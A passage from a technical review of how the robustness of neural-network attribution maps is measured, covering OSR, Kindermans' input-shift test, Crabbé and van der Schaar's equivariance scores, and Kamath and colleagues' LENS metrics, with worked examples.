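OSR ranked the methods in the same order whether the network was well or badly trained. Robustness-$S_r$, a measure based on how easily changes to the highlighted features alter the prediction, gave very different values for the two kinds of network. Kiourti and colleagues concluded that OSR exposes weaknesses in the attribution method rather than in the network, and can help users choose a method.

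Some changes in the sensitivity ranking matter more than others. SmoothGrad and the gradient could easily swap first and second place on MNIST if their averages were close, but guided backpropagation's fall from third to last on the X-rays is harder to dismiss. The constant order under OSR is also unlikely to be an accident, because even seven methods can be ranked in 5,040 different orders. The order may be constant because OSR is a fair test, but there are other possible explanations.

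SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness under OSR and last for fidelity. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient had low robustness but higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether a trade-off between robustness and fidelity is unavoidable in a trained network.

They measured fidelity with a formula from Bhatt and colleagues. The tester picks a random set $S$ of features, replaces them with baseline values, and records how far the output falls. Repeating this for many sets gives the correlation between the fall in output and the total score of the replaced features:

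$$\mu_F(x)=\operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x),\ \ f(x)-f(x_{S\leftarrow x'})\Big)$$

Here $x_{S\leftarrow x'}$ is the input after the replacement. For MNIST, the sets contained 392 pixels, half the image, and the baseline was black. For the X-rays, the sets contained 1,500 of about 150,000 colour values, because computation with larger sets took too long. The fidelity scores therefore measure the effect of replacing half the input for MNIST but only about 1% of it for the X-rays.

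The formula also favours some methods for a reason unrelated to error. For the linear model $f=x_1+2x_2$ at the input $(4,1)$, replacing only the first feature with a baseline of zero lowers the output by 4, and replacing only the second lowers it by 2. Input×Gradient gives these same values, $(4,2)$, as its scores, so its correlation is 1. The gradient, $(1,2)$, gives the slopes correctly, but its correlation is −1.

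Yeh and colleagues had recommended comparing these two kinds of map separately for a similar reason. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, and estimating a feature's effect on the output requires multiplying the gradient by the change in that feature. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients already include that multiplication. SmoothGrad averages gradients, so unless Kiourti and colleagues first multiplied its scores by the input, it may have come last partly because of this mismatch, as well as because it described the network poorly. The mismatch would handicap the plain gradient too, so it doesn't explain why SmoothGrad did worse than the gradient.

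### Reasons for the constant order

OSR measures the raw $\ell_2$ distance between maps, so it has the problem of scale that led Agarwal and colleagues to use percentage changes. Suppose three methods produce maps of typical length 0.1, 1 and 10, and all three are so unstable that each new map is unrelated to the old one and at right angles to it. The distances would be about 0.14, 1.4 and 14, and the first method would look a hundred times more robust than the last. The methods would also rank in the same order on every network, accurate or not, where their maps kept the same relative lengths.

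*FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, uses a simpler remedy than percentages. It divides each map by its length before computing sensitivity, so the score reflects the map's pattern rather than its overall scale. All three methods in the example would then score 1.4.

Scale probably does not explain the whole OSR ranking. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, multiplying the gradient by the input makes the scores smaller, which should give Input×Gradient an advantage, yet it ranked low for robustness. This argument would fail if Kiourti and colleagues standardised the images first, as many researchers do, because some pixel values would then exceed 1. Recomputing OSR with maps rescaled to equal length would show how much of the ranking depends on scale.

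Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's experiments show that a constant order can arise even when scale has no effect. They applied four attribution methods to four pretrained networks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They kept only the altered images whose predicted class stayed the same and set no limit on how much the logit could change. Their score is the average of three measures that don't depend on the scale of the maps: structural similarity after rescaling, Spearman correlation converted to a range of 0 to 1, and the overlap between the 100 highest-scored features. A higher score means a more stable map.

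| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| MS-COCO | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The methods ranked in the same order on every dataset, with GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, in third place. The order stayed the same even though the networks were poorly matched to two of the datasets. For CIFAR-10, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarged the images and kept the networks' original 1,000 ImageNet classes. For MS-COCO, they replaced the last layer with a new one for 80 categories, apparently without training it. If the ranking stays the same with an untrained last layer, it probably depends heavily on how each method works. Grad-CAM, for example, produces a coarse map of 7 by 7 cells, which smooths out small changes.

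The scores come from samples of uneven size, and some of the published figures conflict. About a third of the images kept their predicted class under rotation and noise, but only about 1 per cent or fewer did under the other changes. The highest rates reported for the five changes average 41 per cent, yet the reported average for ImageNet is 63 per cent. The ranking is still relevant to OSR because it shows that a test can produce a constant order without limiting the logit. The constant order that Kiourti and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that the limit made their test fairer.

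A constant order is not always desirable either. Suppose one network averages its inputs, $f=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$, and another returns the larger input. For both of the earlier inputs, $(1,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1)$, the first network outputs 0.995 and the second outputs 1.

| Network | Movement of the gradient map | Movement of the Shapley map | More robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two numbers | 0 | 0.007 | Gradient |
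| Larger of two numbers | 1.41 | 0.014 | Shapley values |

The gradient of the averaging network is $(0.5,\,0.5)$ everywhere, so it doesn't change with the input. The Shapley scores are half of each input, so they change slightly when the input does. Which method is more robust depends on the network, and a test that ranked the two methods the same way on both networks would be wrong about one of the networks.

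Real networks can differ in the same way. A badly trained network may be smoother or more sharply curved than a well-trained one, and averaging over a region helps a method more where the gradient changes direction quickly. A change in the sensitivity ranking may therefore be a correct measurement. To show that it is a bias, Kiourti and colleagues would need cases where they knew the correct ranking independently.

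### Close logits and similar behaviour

OSR can separate weaknesses of the attribution method from weaknesses of the network only if the network behaves similarly on two inputs with similar logits. But one logit captures only part of the network's behaviour. In the following examples, a two-class network predicts the first class for the original image, with logits of 10 and 4.

| Logits of the second image | Change in the first logit | Probability of the first class |
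|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 0 | 0.998 → 0.12 |
| 5 and 4 | 5 | 0.998 → 0.73 |
| 16 and 10 | 6 | 0.998 → 0.998 |

Kiourti and colleagues used a limit of $\delta=5$ for the generated images they show. With that limit, the first two images satisfy the output condition and the third does not, even though the probabilities stay the same only for the third. For the first image, the network predicts the other class. Also requiring the same predicted class would exclude that image but not the second.

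Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, explain why this happens. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g(x)$. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions for every input and still have different gradient maps. They conclude that a single logit and its gradient are "meaningless on their own", although most attribution methods for classifiers explain a single logit.

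This affects both parts of OSR, since adding $g$ can change which inputs count as similar and how much the maps change. A tester could instead use the predicted class's logit minus that of the next most likely class, which cancels $g$. Yang and Kim's condition on the logits of all classes excludes the first two images in the table, but also the third.

The same value of $\delta$ can also be strict for one network and loose for another. If one network's logits typically range over 50 units and another's over 5, a limit of 5 is a tenth of the first range and all of the second. Badly trained networks may well have smaller logits, because they are often less confident. The limit would then have been loosest for the networks whose poor training OSR was supposed to correct for.

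Even a limit of zero on the output difference would not guarantee similar gradients. The function $f(x)=0.01\sin(1000x)$ always stays between −0.01 and 0.01. Its output is zero at both $x=0$ and $x\approx0.003$, but its slope is 10 at the first point and −10 at the second. A gradient map that shows this reversal is correct, but its OSR would be poor. OSR would penalize the attribution method for a change caused by the network, which is the error Kiourti and colleagues set out to remove.

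Dombrowski and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice by manipulating photographs to produce arbitrary attribution maps while keeping the network's output almost constant. The definition of similar inputs does not exclude these photographs, provided that the logit also stayed within the limit. If they do not affect the OSR score, it is because the generator rarely produces them.

OSR is also an average, so rare inputs have little effect on it. If one in a thousand similar inputs moved a map by 1.41 and the others didn't move it at all, the score would be 0.0014. An average suits someone who wants to know how a map behaves under ordinary variation, and it fits the aim of keeping adversarial inputs out of the test. But for someone worried about deliberate manipulation, the one harmful input matters more than the other 999. Reporting the largest distance as well would help, although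 a search of generated images could still miss the worst case.

### Earlier tests based on the network's behaviour

Kiourti and colleagues describe OSR as the first metric meant to separate weaknesses of attribution methods from those of the network. Several earlier tests had a similar purpose, including Yang and Kim's input independence rate and Relative Output Stability. Bhatt and colleagues also wanted similar explanations for nearby inputs with similar outputs, though their formula is stricter. A catalogue of evaluation metrics by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists some tests that require the same prediction for altered inputs and others that require similar logits.

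The closest precedent comes from research on graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, where atoms are the points of a graph and bonds are the links. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, make small changes to a graph and keep a changed version only if it passes two checks. The predicted label must stay the same, and the difference in the network's behaviour must be at most $\delta$:

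$$\|\mathcal L(x)-\mathcal L(\tilde x)\|_p\le\delta$$

Here $\mathcal L$ can be the logits or the internal representation. The score is the largest cosine distance between the explanation of the original graph and that of any remaining changed version. Cosine distance measures the angle between two lists of scores, so it does not depend on their scale.

This test appeared three years before OSR and already limits the change in the output by a fixed amount. It also avoids several of OSR's problems. The label check excludes cases in which another class overtakes the original one, the cosine distance removes the effect of the scores' overall size, and the maximum gives weight to harmful inputs. The test can still penalise a correct explanation, because two graphs with nearly equal logits can have different gradients. The results also show that passing such a test does not make an explanation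 accurate. On synthetic graphs with known correct explanations, PGExplainer was the most stable method, but SubgraphX was the most accurate.

Kiourti and colleagues introduced the generator and the comparison of accurate with inaccurate networks. The comparison is more useful because researchers can repeat it with other measures and without a GAN. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, who do not cite the paper, say future research should separate a method's own stability from the effect of how well the network fits the data. They also leave open whether limiting the change in confidence would alter their results.

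## Tests in which the network provably behaves the same

The gradient can change even when the change in the logit is limited, so limiting the logit's change doesn't show whether the network or the attribution method caused an attribution map to change. Some researchers instead use tests in which they can prove algebraically that the network behaves the same. One test changes the numbers that encode an image and adjusts the network so that every neuron responds exactly as before. Another applies transformations that the network is designed to ignore, such as listing a molecule's atoms in a different order, so the output cannot change.

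### Shifting the data and correcting the bias

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add the same vector $m$ to every input in a dataset. They then replace the bias $b$ of each first-layer neuron, whose weights are $w$, with $b-w\cdot m$. The shift cancels out:

$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

The first layer outputs the same activations as before, so all later layers do too. The gradient with respect to the input also stays the same. If the attribution map changes, the change therefore comes from something that did not affect the computation.

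For example, take a network with a single linear neuron with weights $(3,1)$ and bias 0, and shift every input by $(1,1)$. The corrected bias is $-4$.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Input×Gradient | (3, 2) | (6, 3) |

The original Input×Gradient scores add up to the output of 5. The shifted scores add up to 9, and the difference is the bias, which is not part of any feature's score.

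Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST digits, using a three-layer fully connected network with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The original encoding runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the shifted one from −1 to 0. The digits are white on black, so in the original encoding Input×Gradient can give nonzero scores only to the strokes. In the shifted encoding, pure white is 0, so the black background gets the scores instead.

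Another test used a shift that varied from pixel to pixel in a checkered-box pattern. The table shows whether the maps stayed the same. PatternAttribution takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift does not affect.

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkered shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same | Same |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Same | Changed |
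| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Changed | Changed |
| Input×Gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Changed | Changed |

Guided backpropagation also passed under the uniform shift. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged.

The black baseline fills an image with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, computed after the shift. It therefore changes by the same amount as the data when the shift is uniform, but it cannot match a shift that varies across pixels, because it has the same value everywhere.

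Someone who controls the encoding can even choose the map in advance. To make Input×Gradient return the scores $\hat s$ for one particular input, the shift has to be

$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\nabla f(x)}-x$$

with the division done feature by feature. In the two-feature example, the shift $(-1,8)$ turns the input into $(0,10)$ and the map into $(0,10)$, so the second feature gets all the credit. With the corrected bias of $-5$, the output is still 5. Kindermans and colleagues used this formula with a drawing of a cat, and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the maps of every attribution method in that experiment except PatternAttribution. They pointed out that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might miss the same manipulation in audio or text.

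### A baseline that moves with the data

Tan (2022) objected in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* that the comparison of baselines was unfair, because the black baseline moves with the data while the zero baseline does not. In the example, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $(3,2)$ before the shift and $(6,3)$ after it. If the baseline also moves by $(1,1)$, the map after the shift is $(3\cdot(2-1),\ 1\cdot(3-1))=(3,2)$, the same as before.

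The objection is sound, because on MNIST a baseline of zero is a black image in the original encoding and a white one in the shifted encoding. As in the earlier example of a product of two numbers, changing the baseline changes what the attributions measure, so both maps can be correct.

Economists and computer scientists had already stated the same idea as an axiom, called affine scale invariance. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes it as requiring that a feature's zero point and units not determine its attribution. Suppose a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit. If someone converts the input and the baseline to Celsius, and the model converts them back before using them, the attributions should stay the same, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*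 (2011) proves that the axiom holds for a family of methods that includes the Shapley value and the method from economics on which Integrated Gradients is based.

The constant shift is the special case in which only the zero point changes. Integrated Gradients therefore passes under any constant shift, including the checkered box and the cat, if every pixel of the baseline moves with the corresponding pixel of the data. If the biases are correct, the shifted network responds to each point on the shifted path exactly as the original did to the original point, so the integrals must be equal. Tan reported that moving the baseline this way failed for a cross-shaped shift and argued that the shifted network was effectively a new one, but the failure probably came from the set-up.

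The plain gradient, which passed the constant-shift test, fails the broader axiom. An output that rises by 1 per degree Fahrenheit rises by 1.8 per degree Celsius, so changing a feature's units can change which feature ranks first.

The test is therefore weak evidence against Integrated Gradients, but it shows that zero is not a neutral baseline. Many image programs subtract the average colour before running the network, so zero may mean black in one program and grey in another. This matters most for Input×Gradient, which always measures from zero. Kindermans and colleagues noted that suitable normalisation would have protected many of the methods from the shifts they tested, but did not consider such case-by-case fixes a general solution.

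### Networks with built-in symmetries

The constant-shift test compares two encodings that a user would rarely run side by side. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) keep the network fixed and transform only the input.

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the information in an input unchanged, such as reordering the atoms in the description of a molecule. The symmetries form a group $\mathcal G$: each can be undone, and applying two in a row gives another member of the group. If $gx$ is the input after transformation $g$, a network is invariant when

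$$f(gx)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in } \mathcal G \text{ and every input } x$$

An attribution map for such a network should move with the input. If a heartbeat occurs a second later in a recording, the highlighted stretch should also be a second later. This property is called equivariance. Other explanations, such as a list of the training examples that most influenced a prediction, should not change at all, which is invariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar score the two properties as

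$$\mathrm{Equiv}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}s\big(\phi(gx),\,g\phi(x)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Inv}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}s\big(\phi(gx),\,\phi(x)\big)$$

where $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two maps, so their scale does not matter. A score of 1 is perfect.

The network that returns the larger of two numbers gives the same output when they are swapped. Swapping the entries of $(1,\,0.99)$ gives $(0.99,\,1)$ and changes the gradient map from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. This change is correct here because the attributions should swap with the inputs, although the same movement of 1.41 made the gradient look fragile in the earlier tests. The gradient and the Shapley values with baseline zero both have an equivariance score of 1.

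An unsuitable baseline breaks this pattern. With the baseline $(0.5,\,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(0.5,\,0)$ at the first input and about $(0.48,\,0.02)$ at the second, where equivariance would require $(0,\,0.5)$. The cosine similarity between the obtained and required maps at the second input is 0.04. The overall score is still 0.52 because it averages this value with the score for the identity transformation, which is 1.

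Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that a large class of methods is equivariant when the symmetries only reorder the features and leave the baseline unchanged. By the chain rule, reordering the input to an invariant network reorders the gradient in the same way. The difference between the input and the baseline is reordered too, so its product with the gradient, and hence the Integrated Gradients map, is also reordered in the same way. A similar argument applies to methods that replace one feature at a time with a baseline value.

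Transforming the baseline along with the input also meets the baseline condition. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses this approach to prove that its variant of Integrated Gradients is equivariant under quarter-turns and reflections. A tester can easily turn the baseline to match the input, but a user with a single photograph doesn't know whether the photograph has been turned, so a baseline that these transformations leave unchanged is safer.

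### Results on seven datasets

The experiments covered several kinds of data and network:

| Data | Network | Symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings | Convolutional network | Shifts in time that wrap around |
| Molecules | Graph network | Reordering the atoms |
| 3D shapes made of 1,000 points | Deep Set, which pools the points | Reordering the points |
| Film reviews | Network that reads word counts | Reordering the words |
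| Pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) | Convolutional network | Shifts that wrap around |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100 and STL10) | WideResNet, only roughly invariant | Quarter-turns and reflections |

Crabbé and van der Schaar used between 433 and 1,000 test examples per dataset. The atoms in a molecule or the points in a point cloud can be ordered in too many ways to test them all, so they sampled 50 orderings for each example.

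On the exactly invariant networks, the attribution methods with a fixed baseline of zero behaved as the theorem predicts. Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, which both rely on random values, did not. Feature permutation replaces a feature with its value from another example. In the failures chosen as illustrations, the cosine similarity between the Gradient SHAP map of a shifted clothing picture and the original picture's map, shifted by the same amount, was between 0.06 and 0.21. For one T-shirt, the network gave exactly the same probability for the original and shifted pictures.

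The network cannot have caused that result, but what did is less certain. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute it to random baselines that break the symmetry. Random sampling can also make two maps of the same picture differ, and an average over enough samples might be equivariant even if each sample is not. Running the method twice on the untransformed picture would show how much of the low score comes from sampling noise.

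### Averaging over the symmetries

A method that fails can be repaired by running it on every transformed version of the input and averaging the results:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{inv}}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\phi(gx)$$

Transforming $x$ first only reorders the terms in the sum, so the average stays the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on explanations that detect human concepts, such as whether a picture shows a shoe. Invariance improved as they averaged over more transformations, and became perfect once they used the whole group.

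For attribution maps, this formula would mix up the positions. In the two-number example it would average $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and always return $(0.5,\,0.5)$. Each map has to be transformed back before averaging:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{eq}}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}g^{-1}\phi(gx)$$

With the unsuitable baseline $(0.5,\,0)$, this gives about $(0.26,\,0.24)$ at the first input and $(0.24,\,0.26)$ at the second, which is perfectly equivariant.

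Averaging guarantees a perfect score for any method, so the score is no longer evidence that the map describes the network. Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer methods that have the right symmetry by design and recommend averaging only when none is available.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) extends the averaging idea to vision transformers, where even a small shift of the image changes what each patch contains. It averages the maps from 50 copies of the image, each slightly rotated at random and with added noise, after rotating the maps back. It also discards the part of the gradient that reflects how the network's internal weighting changes with the input. On four networks, the highest-scored point fell inside the object about 1 to 12 percentage points more often than with the best competing method.

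Those gains are in localization and do not show that the map is faithful. Wróbel and colleagues use the averaging to suppress grid-like patterns that, by their own account, "contribute to the model's overall behavior", because these patterns do little to explain an individual prediction. A developer looking for flaws in the network might want to see them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses similar averaging, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, small shifts and flips. It does not claim exact equivariance, because these transformations do not form a group. Two rotations of 10 degrees, for example, combine into one of 20, which is outside the permitted range.

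### Equal outputs from different activations

The constant-shift test keeps every activation the same, but a symmetry guarantees only that the output stays the same. The network may still compute that output in a different way, just as it may when only the labels match.

The two-unit network from the earlier example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, gives the same output at $(1,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1)$, but its hidden activations change from 0.01 and 0.99 to 0 and 1. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation pass each neuron's score back only through its positive weights. These versions give the maps $(0.01,\,0.99)$ and $(0,\,1)$, so nearly all the credit goes to the second feature both times. The second map should be the first with its entries swapped, $(0.99,\,0.01)$, but its cosine with that map is only about 0.01.

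Favouring one input is an error if the map is meant to explain the function, which treats both inputs alike. If the map is meant to explain the activations, however, the difference reflects a real asymmetry, because most of the output passes through the unit that reads only the second number.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) avoids this ambiguity with a stricter condition. It proves that its version of relevance propagation for vision transformers is equivariant if transforming the image leaves the logit unchanged and only rearranges the activations at every layer in the corresponding way. The hidden units in the example violate this condition because swapping the inputs changes their values instead of exchanging those values between units.

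Real networks often violate it too. Swin, a widely used transformer, processes an image in windows at fixed positions, so shifting the image changes which pixels share a window. Even for shifts by whole windows, the activations of a pretrained Swin drifted by about 0.07. The rank correlation between the shifted image's attribution map and the shifted original map was about 0.90 for HiLRP and between 0.41 and 0.61 for a gradient map. Because the activations drifted, the gradient map's lower correlation could partly reflect real changes in the gradient.

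### Approximate symmetries and other inputs

Few networks have exact symmetries. Crabbé and van der Schaar's convolutional networks needed padding that wraps around the edges and pooling over the whole image to be exactly symmetric, and most language models are sensitive to word order. The framework doesn't cover tables such as a lender's records, because exchanging income and age changes the meaning of the input. Even a symmetry that looks natural may be wrong for the task. For example, a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side.

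A small departure from exact symmetry can greatly change the maps. When Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a WideResNet, its predictions remained almost invariant, but its gradients lost much of their equivariance. Networks that had learned to tolerate shifts by training on shifted examples showed the same problem. On photographs from a dataset not used to train the STL10 network, the average equivariance was 0.87 for Integrated Gradients, 0.85 for DeepLIFT and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP. These scores don't reflect flaws in the methods alone, since a faithful map of a slightly asymmetric network should be slightly asymmetric.

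Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, treat such inconsistency as a possible fault of the network. A classifier may recognise an object from one region in the original photograph and from a different one after the photograph is flipped. They train the network to use corresponding regions in both versions, but warn that two attribution maps can agree even when the predictions rest on different evidence.

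A perfect equivariance score is also little evidence of how stable attributions are between inputs that are not transformed copies of each other. The gradient of the two-number network is perfectly equivariant, but it jumps where the numbers are equal. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared their score with maximum sensitivity on 1,000 heartbeat recordings, with a network that was only approximately invariant. Recordings with more sensitive maps tended to have lower equivariance, but the correlation ranged from −0.62 for Integrated Gradients to only −0.23 for feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value. They recommend using both measures.

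## The view that the fault lies in how maps are compared

In the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, random noise displaced most of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels but hardly changed the overall shape of the maps. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, blame results like this on the measure, top-$k$ intersection. It counts a pixel as lost whether its high score has moved to the next pixel or across the picture, so a method can look fragile because of shifts of one or two pixels that no user would notice.

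Their main evidence is that random noise can look like a strong attack. On the small clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, an attack lowered the top-100 intersection of Integrated Gradients maps to 0.38, while random noise lowered it to 0.54 and a single random pattern added to every picture lowered it to 0.53. The gap between noise and attack was much larger on photographs of flowers, where the intersection was 0.82 after noise and 0.18 after the attack. The noise was also much stronger on the small pictures, where it could change each pixel by 0.1 of the full range on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on MNIST, compared with about 0.03 on the flowers.

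### Scores that tolerate small shifts

Kamath and colleagues call their alternative measures locality-sensitive, or LENS. Let $S$ be the $k$ highest-scored pixels of the original map and $T$ those of the map after the perturbation. $N_w(S)$ contains every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$, so each pixel in $S$ gets a square window with sides of $2w+1$ pixels. The two scores are

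$$\text{precision}=\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. With $w=0$, both equal the top-$k$ intersection.

Two grids with $k=3$ show how the scores work. $S$ marks the original top pixels and $T$ the new ones:

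$$\begin{matrix}\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\\cdot&S&T&\cdot&\cdot\\\cdot&S&T&\cdot&\cdot\\\cdot&S&T&\cdot&\cdot\\\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\end{matrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{matrix}\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&T\\\cdot&S&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\\cdot&S&T&\cdot&\cdot\\\cdot&S&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&T\end{matrix}$$

The top-3 intersection is 0 in both grids, because no pixel is in both sets. In the left grid, the line has moved one column to the right, so with $w=1$ both precision and recall are 1. In the right grid, precision is still 1, because the middle $T$ touches all three original pixels. Recall is only 1/3, because the other two new pixels are in distant corners, a change that precision alone would not reveal.

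For rank correlation, Kamath and colleagues first replace each score by the average over its window, then compute Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient as usual:

$$\tilde\phi_{ij}=\frac{1}{(2w+1)^2}\sum_{(p,q)\in N_w(i,j)}\phi_{pq}$$

Averaging lets a measure distinguish small shifts from large ones. Suppose a map has a single pixel with a score of 9 and zeros elsewhere. If that score moves to another pixel in the same row, the $\ell_2$ distance between the old and new maps is 12.7 whether it moves by one column or by ten. With $w=1$, averaging turns the single score into a three-by-three block of ones, and the distance becomes 2.4 for a move of one column and 4.2 for a move of ten.

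### Results with Integrated Gradients

The table gives average scores for Integrated Gradients on ordinarily trained networks under the top-$k$ attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. The value of $k$ is 100 for the two sets of small images and 1,000 for the photographs.

| Data and window | Perturbation | Top-$k$ intersection | LENS precision | LENS recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $w=1$ | Attack | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
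| | Noise | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST, $w=1$ | Attack | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| | Noise | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Flowers, $w=2$ | Attack | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| | Noise | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, $w=3$ | Attack | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| | Noise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Kamath and colleagues stress that precision is above 90 per cent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the intersection is near 40 per cent. For one flower photograph they show, the intersection after the attack was 0.14, while precision was 0.37 with $w=1$ and 0.62 with $w=2$.

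Some increase is guaranteed, because a larger window can only add matches. The increase therefore needs to be compared with what chance would produce. If the new top pixels were scattered at random over an image of $n$ pixels, the expected precision, ignoring the edges, would be about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{(2w+1)^2}$$

Randomly scattered pixels score 0.71 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.79 for the flowers with $w=2$, and 0.62 for ImageNet with $w=3$. The flower photograph's 0.62 is below the random score of 0.79, so it is weak evidence that its two maps are close. Real top pixels tend to cluster, and when a cluster moves away, the pixels in the original region have no matches.

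The case for tolerance is strongest on Fashion-MNIST, where precision and recall were both above 0.9, so most of the attack's effect was local. On MNIST, 38 per cent of the new top pixels were more than one pixel from any original top pixel. On ImageNet, tolerance raised the score for noise from 0.31 to 0.85 but left the score for the attack at about 0.3. Kamath and colleagues are right that top-$k$ intersection exaggerates the effect of noise on photographs, but the deliberate attacks moved the maps.

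These attacks were also designed to lower the top-$k$ intersection, not the LENS scores. Kamath and colleagues tried to build an attack against LENS precision, but it was weaker than the original by both measures. They concluded that such attacks may need fundamentally different ideas. The LENS scores may therefore overstate how well the maps would withstand an attack designed to lower those scores.

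### Shifts that matter and windows that hide them

A one-pixel shift in an attribution map can matter. In a handwritten digit, it can move the attribution from the edge of a stroke to the blank background, which would suggest that the network responds to something else. In a coarse medical scan, it could move the attribution to different tissue.

*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) describes shifts of this kind in maps for a weather-forecasting network. Moderate noise increased the forecast error by less than 1 per cent, but moved the centre of the attribution map by 10 to 15 kilometres on average, mostly by shifting attribution to neighbouring positions. The paper treats this as a failure of the attribution method, although the network may have used different evidence to produce a stable forecast. In either case, neighbouring positions can be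 far enough apart to matter.

The study measures the shifts with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far attribution must move to turn one map into the other. For the map with a single nonzero pixel, moving the pixel one column gives a distance of 1, and moving it ten columns gives a distance of 10. The measure needs no window or cut-off at $k$ pixels, but the user must still decide how large a shift matters.

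LENS requires the tester to choose the window size, $w$, in advance. Kamath and colleagues mostly used $w=1$ for the small pictures, 2 for flowers and 3 for ImageNet, and gave no rule for choosing. The smallest window was the most lenient relative to the size of the picture, because a three-by-three window ($w=1$) covers 1.1 per cent of an MNIST image, while a seven-by-seven window ($w=3$) covers 0.1 per cent of an ImageNet photograph.

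Tables of data have no equivalent of neighbouring pixels. In a loan application, income may be next to age only because of an arbitrary column order, and changing that order would change a similarity score that depends on which columns are adjacent. A tester could instead treat strongly correlated columns as neighbours, but even if debt and income are correlated, a borrower told to reduce debt can't necessarily raise income instead.

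### Spreading out the top pixels

Kamath and colleagues think a second cause of fragility is that a map's top pixels can crowd into one small region, even when the image has several important parts. To spread the pixels out, they select the highest-scored pixel, exclude all others in its window, select the highest-scored pixel that remains, and repeat until they have $k$ pixels. They then compute LENS precision and recall from these "diverse" pixels.

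For the flower photograph with an intersection of 0.14, recall between the diverse pixels reached 0.95 with $w=2$. But a high score is hard to avoid with this setting, because a thousand windows of 25 pixels add up to 25,000 pixels and can cover most of an image that has only 16,384. Averaged over the flower photographs, recall was 0.95 after the attack and 0.97 after random noise, while the ordinary top-$k$ intersection was 0.18 and 0.82 respectively. The diverse version therefore removes nearly all the difference in score between a strong attack and harmless noise.

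Comparing diverse pixels can also hide an attribution method's fragility. After random noise on ImageNet images, the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation had a LENS recall of 0.25, while the other five methods scored between 0.65 and 0.79. When the comparison used diverse pixels, relevance propagation scored 0.75 and the others scored between 0.81 and 0.87.

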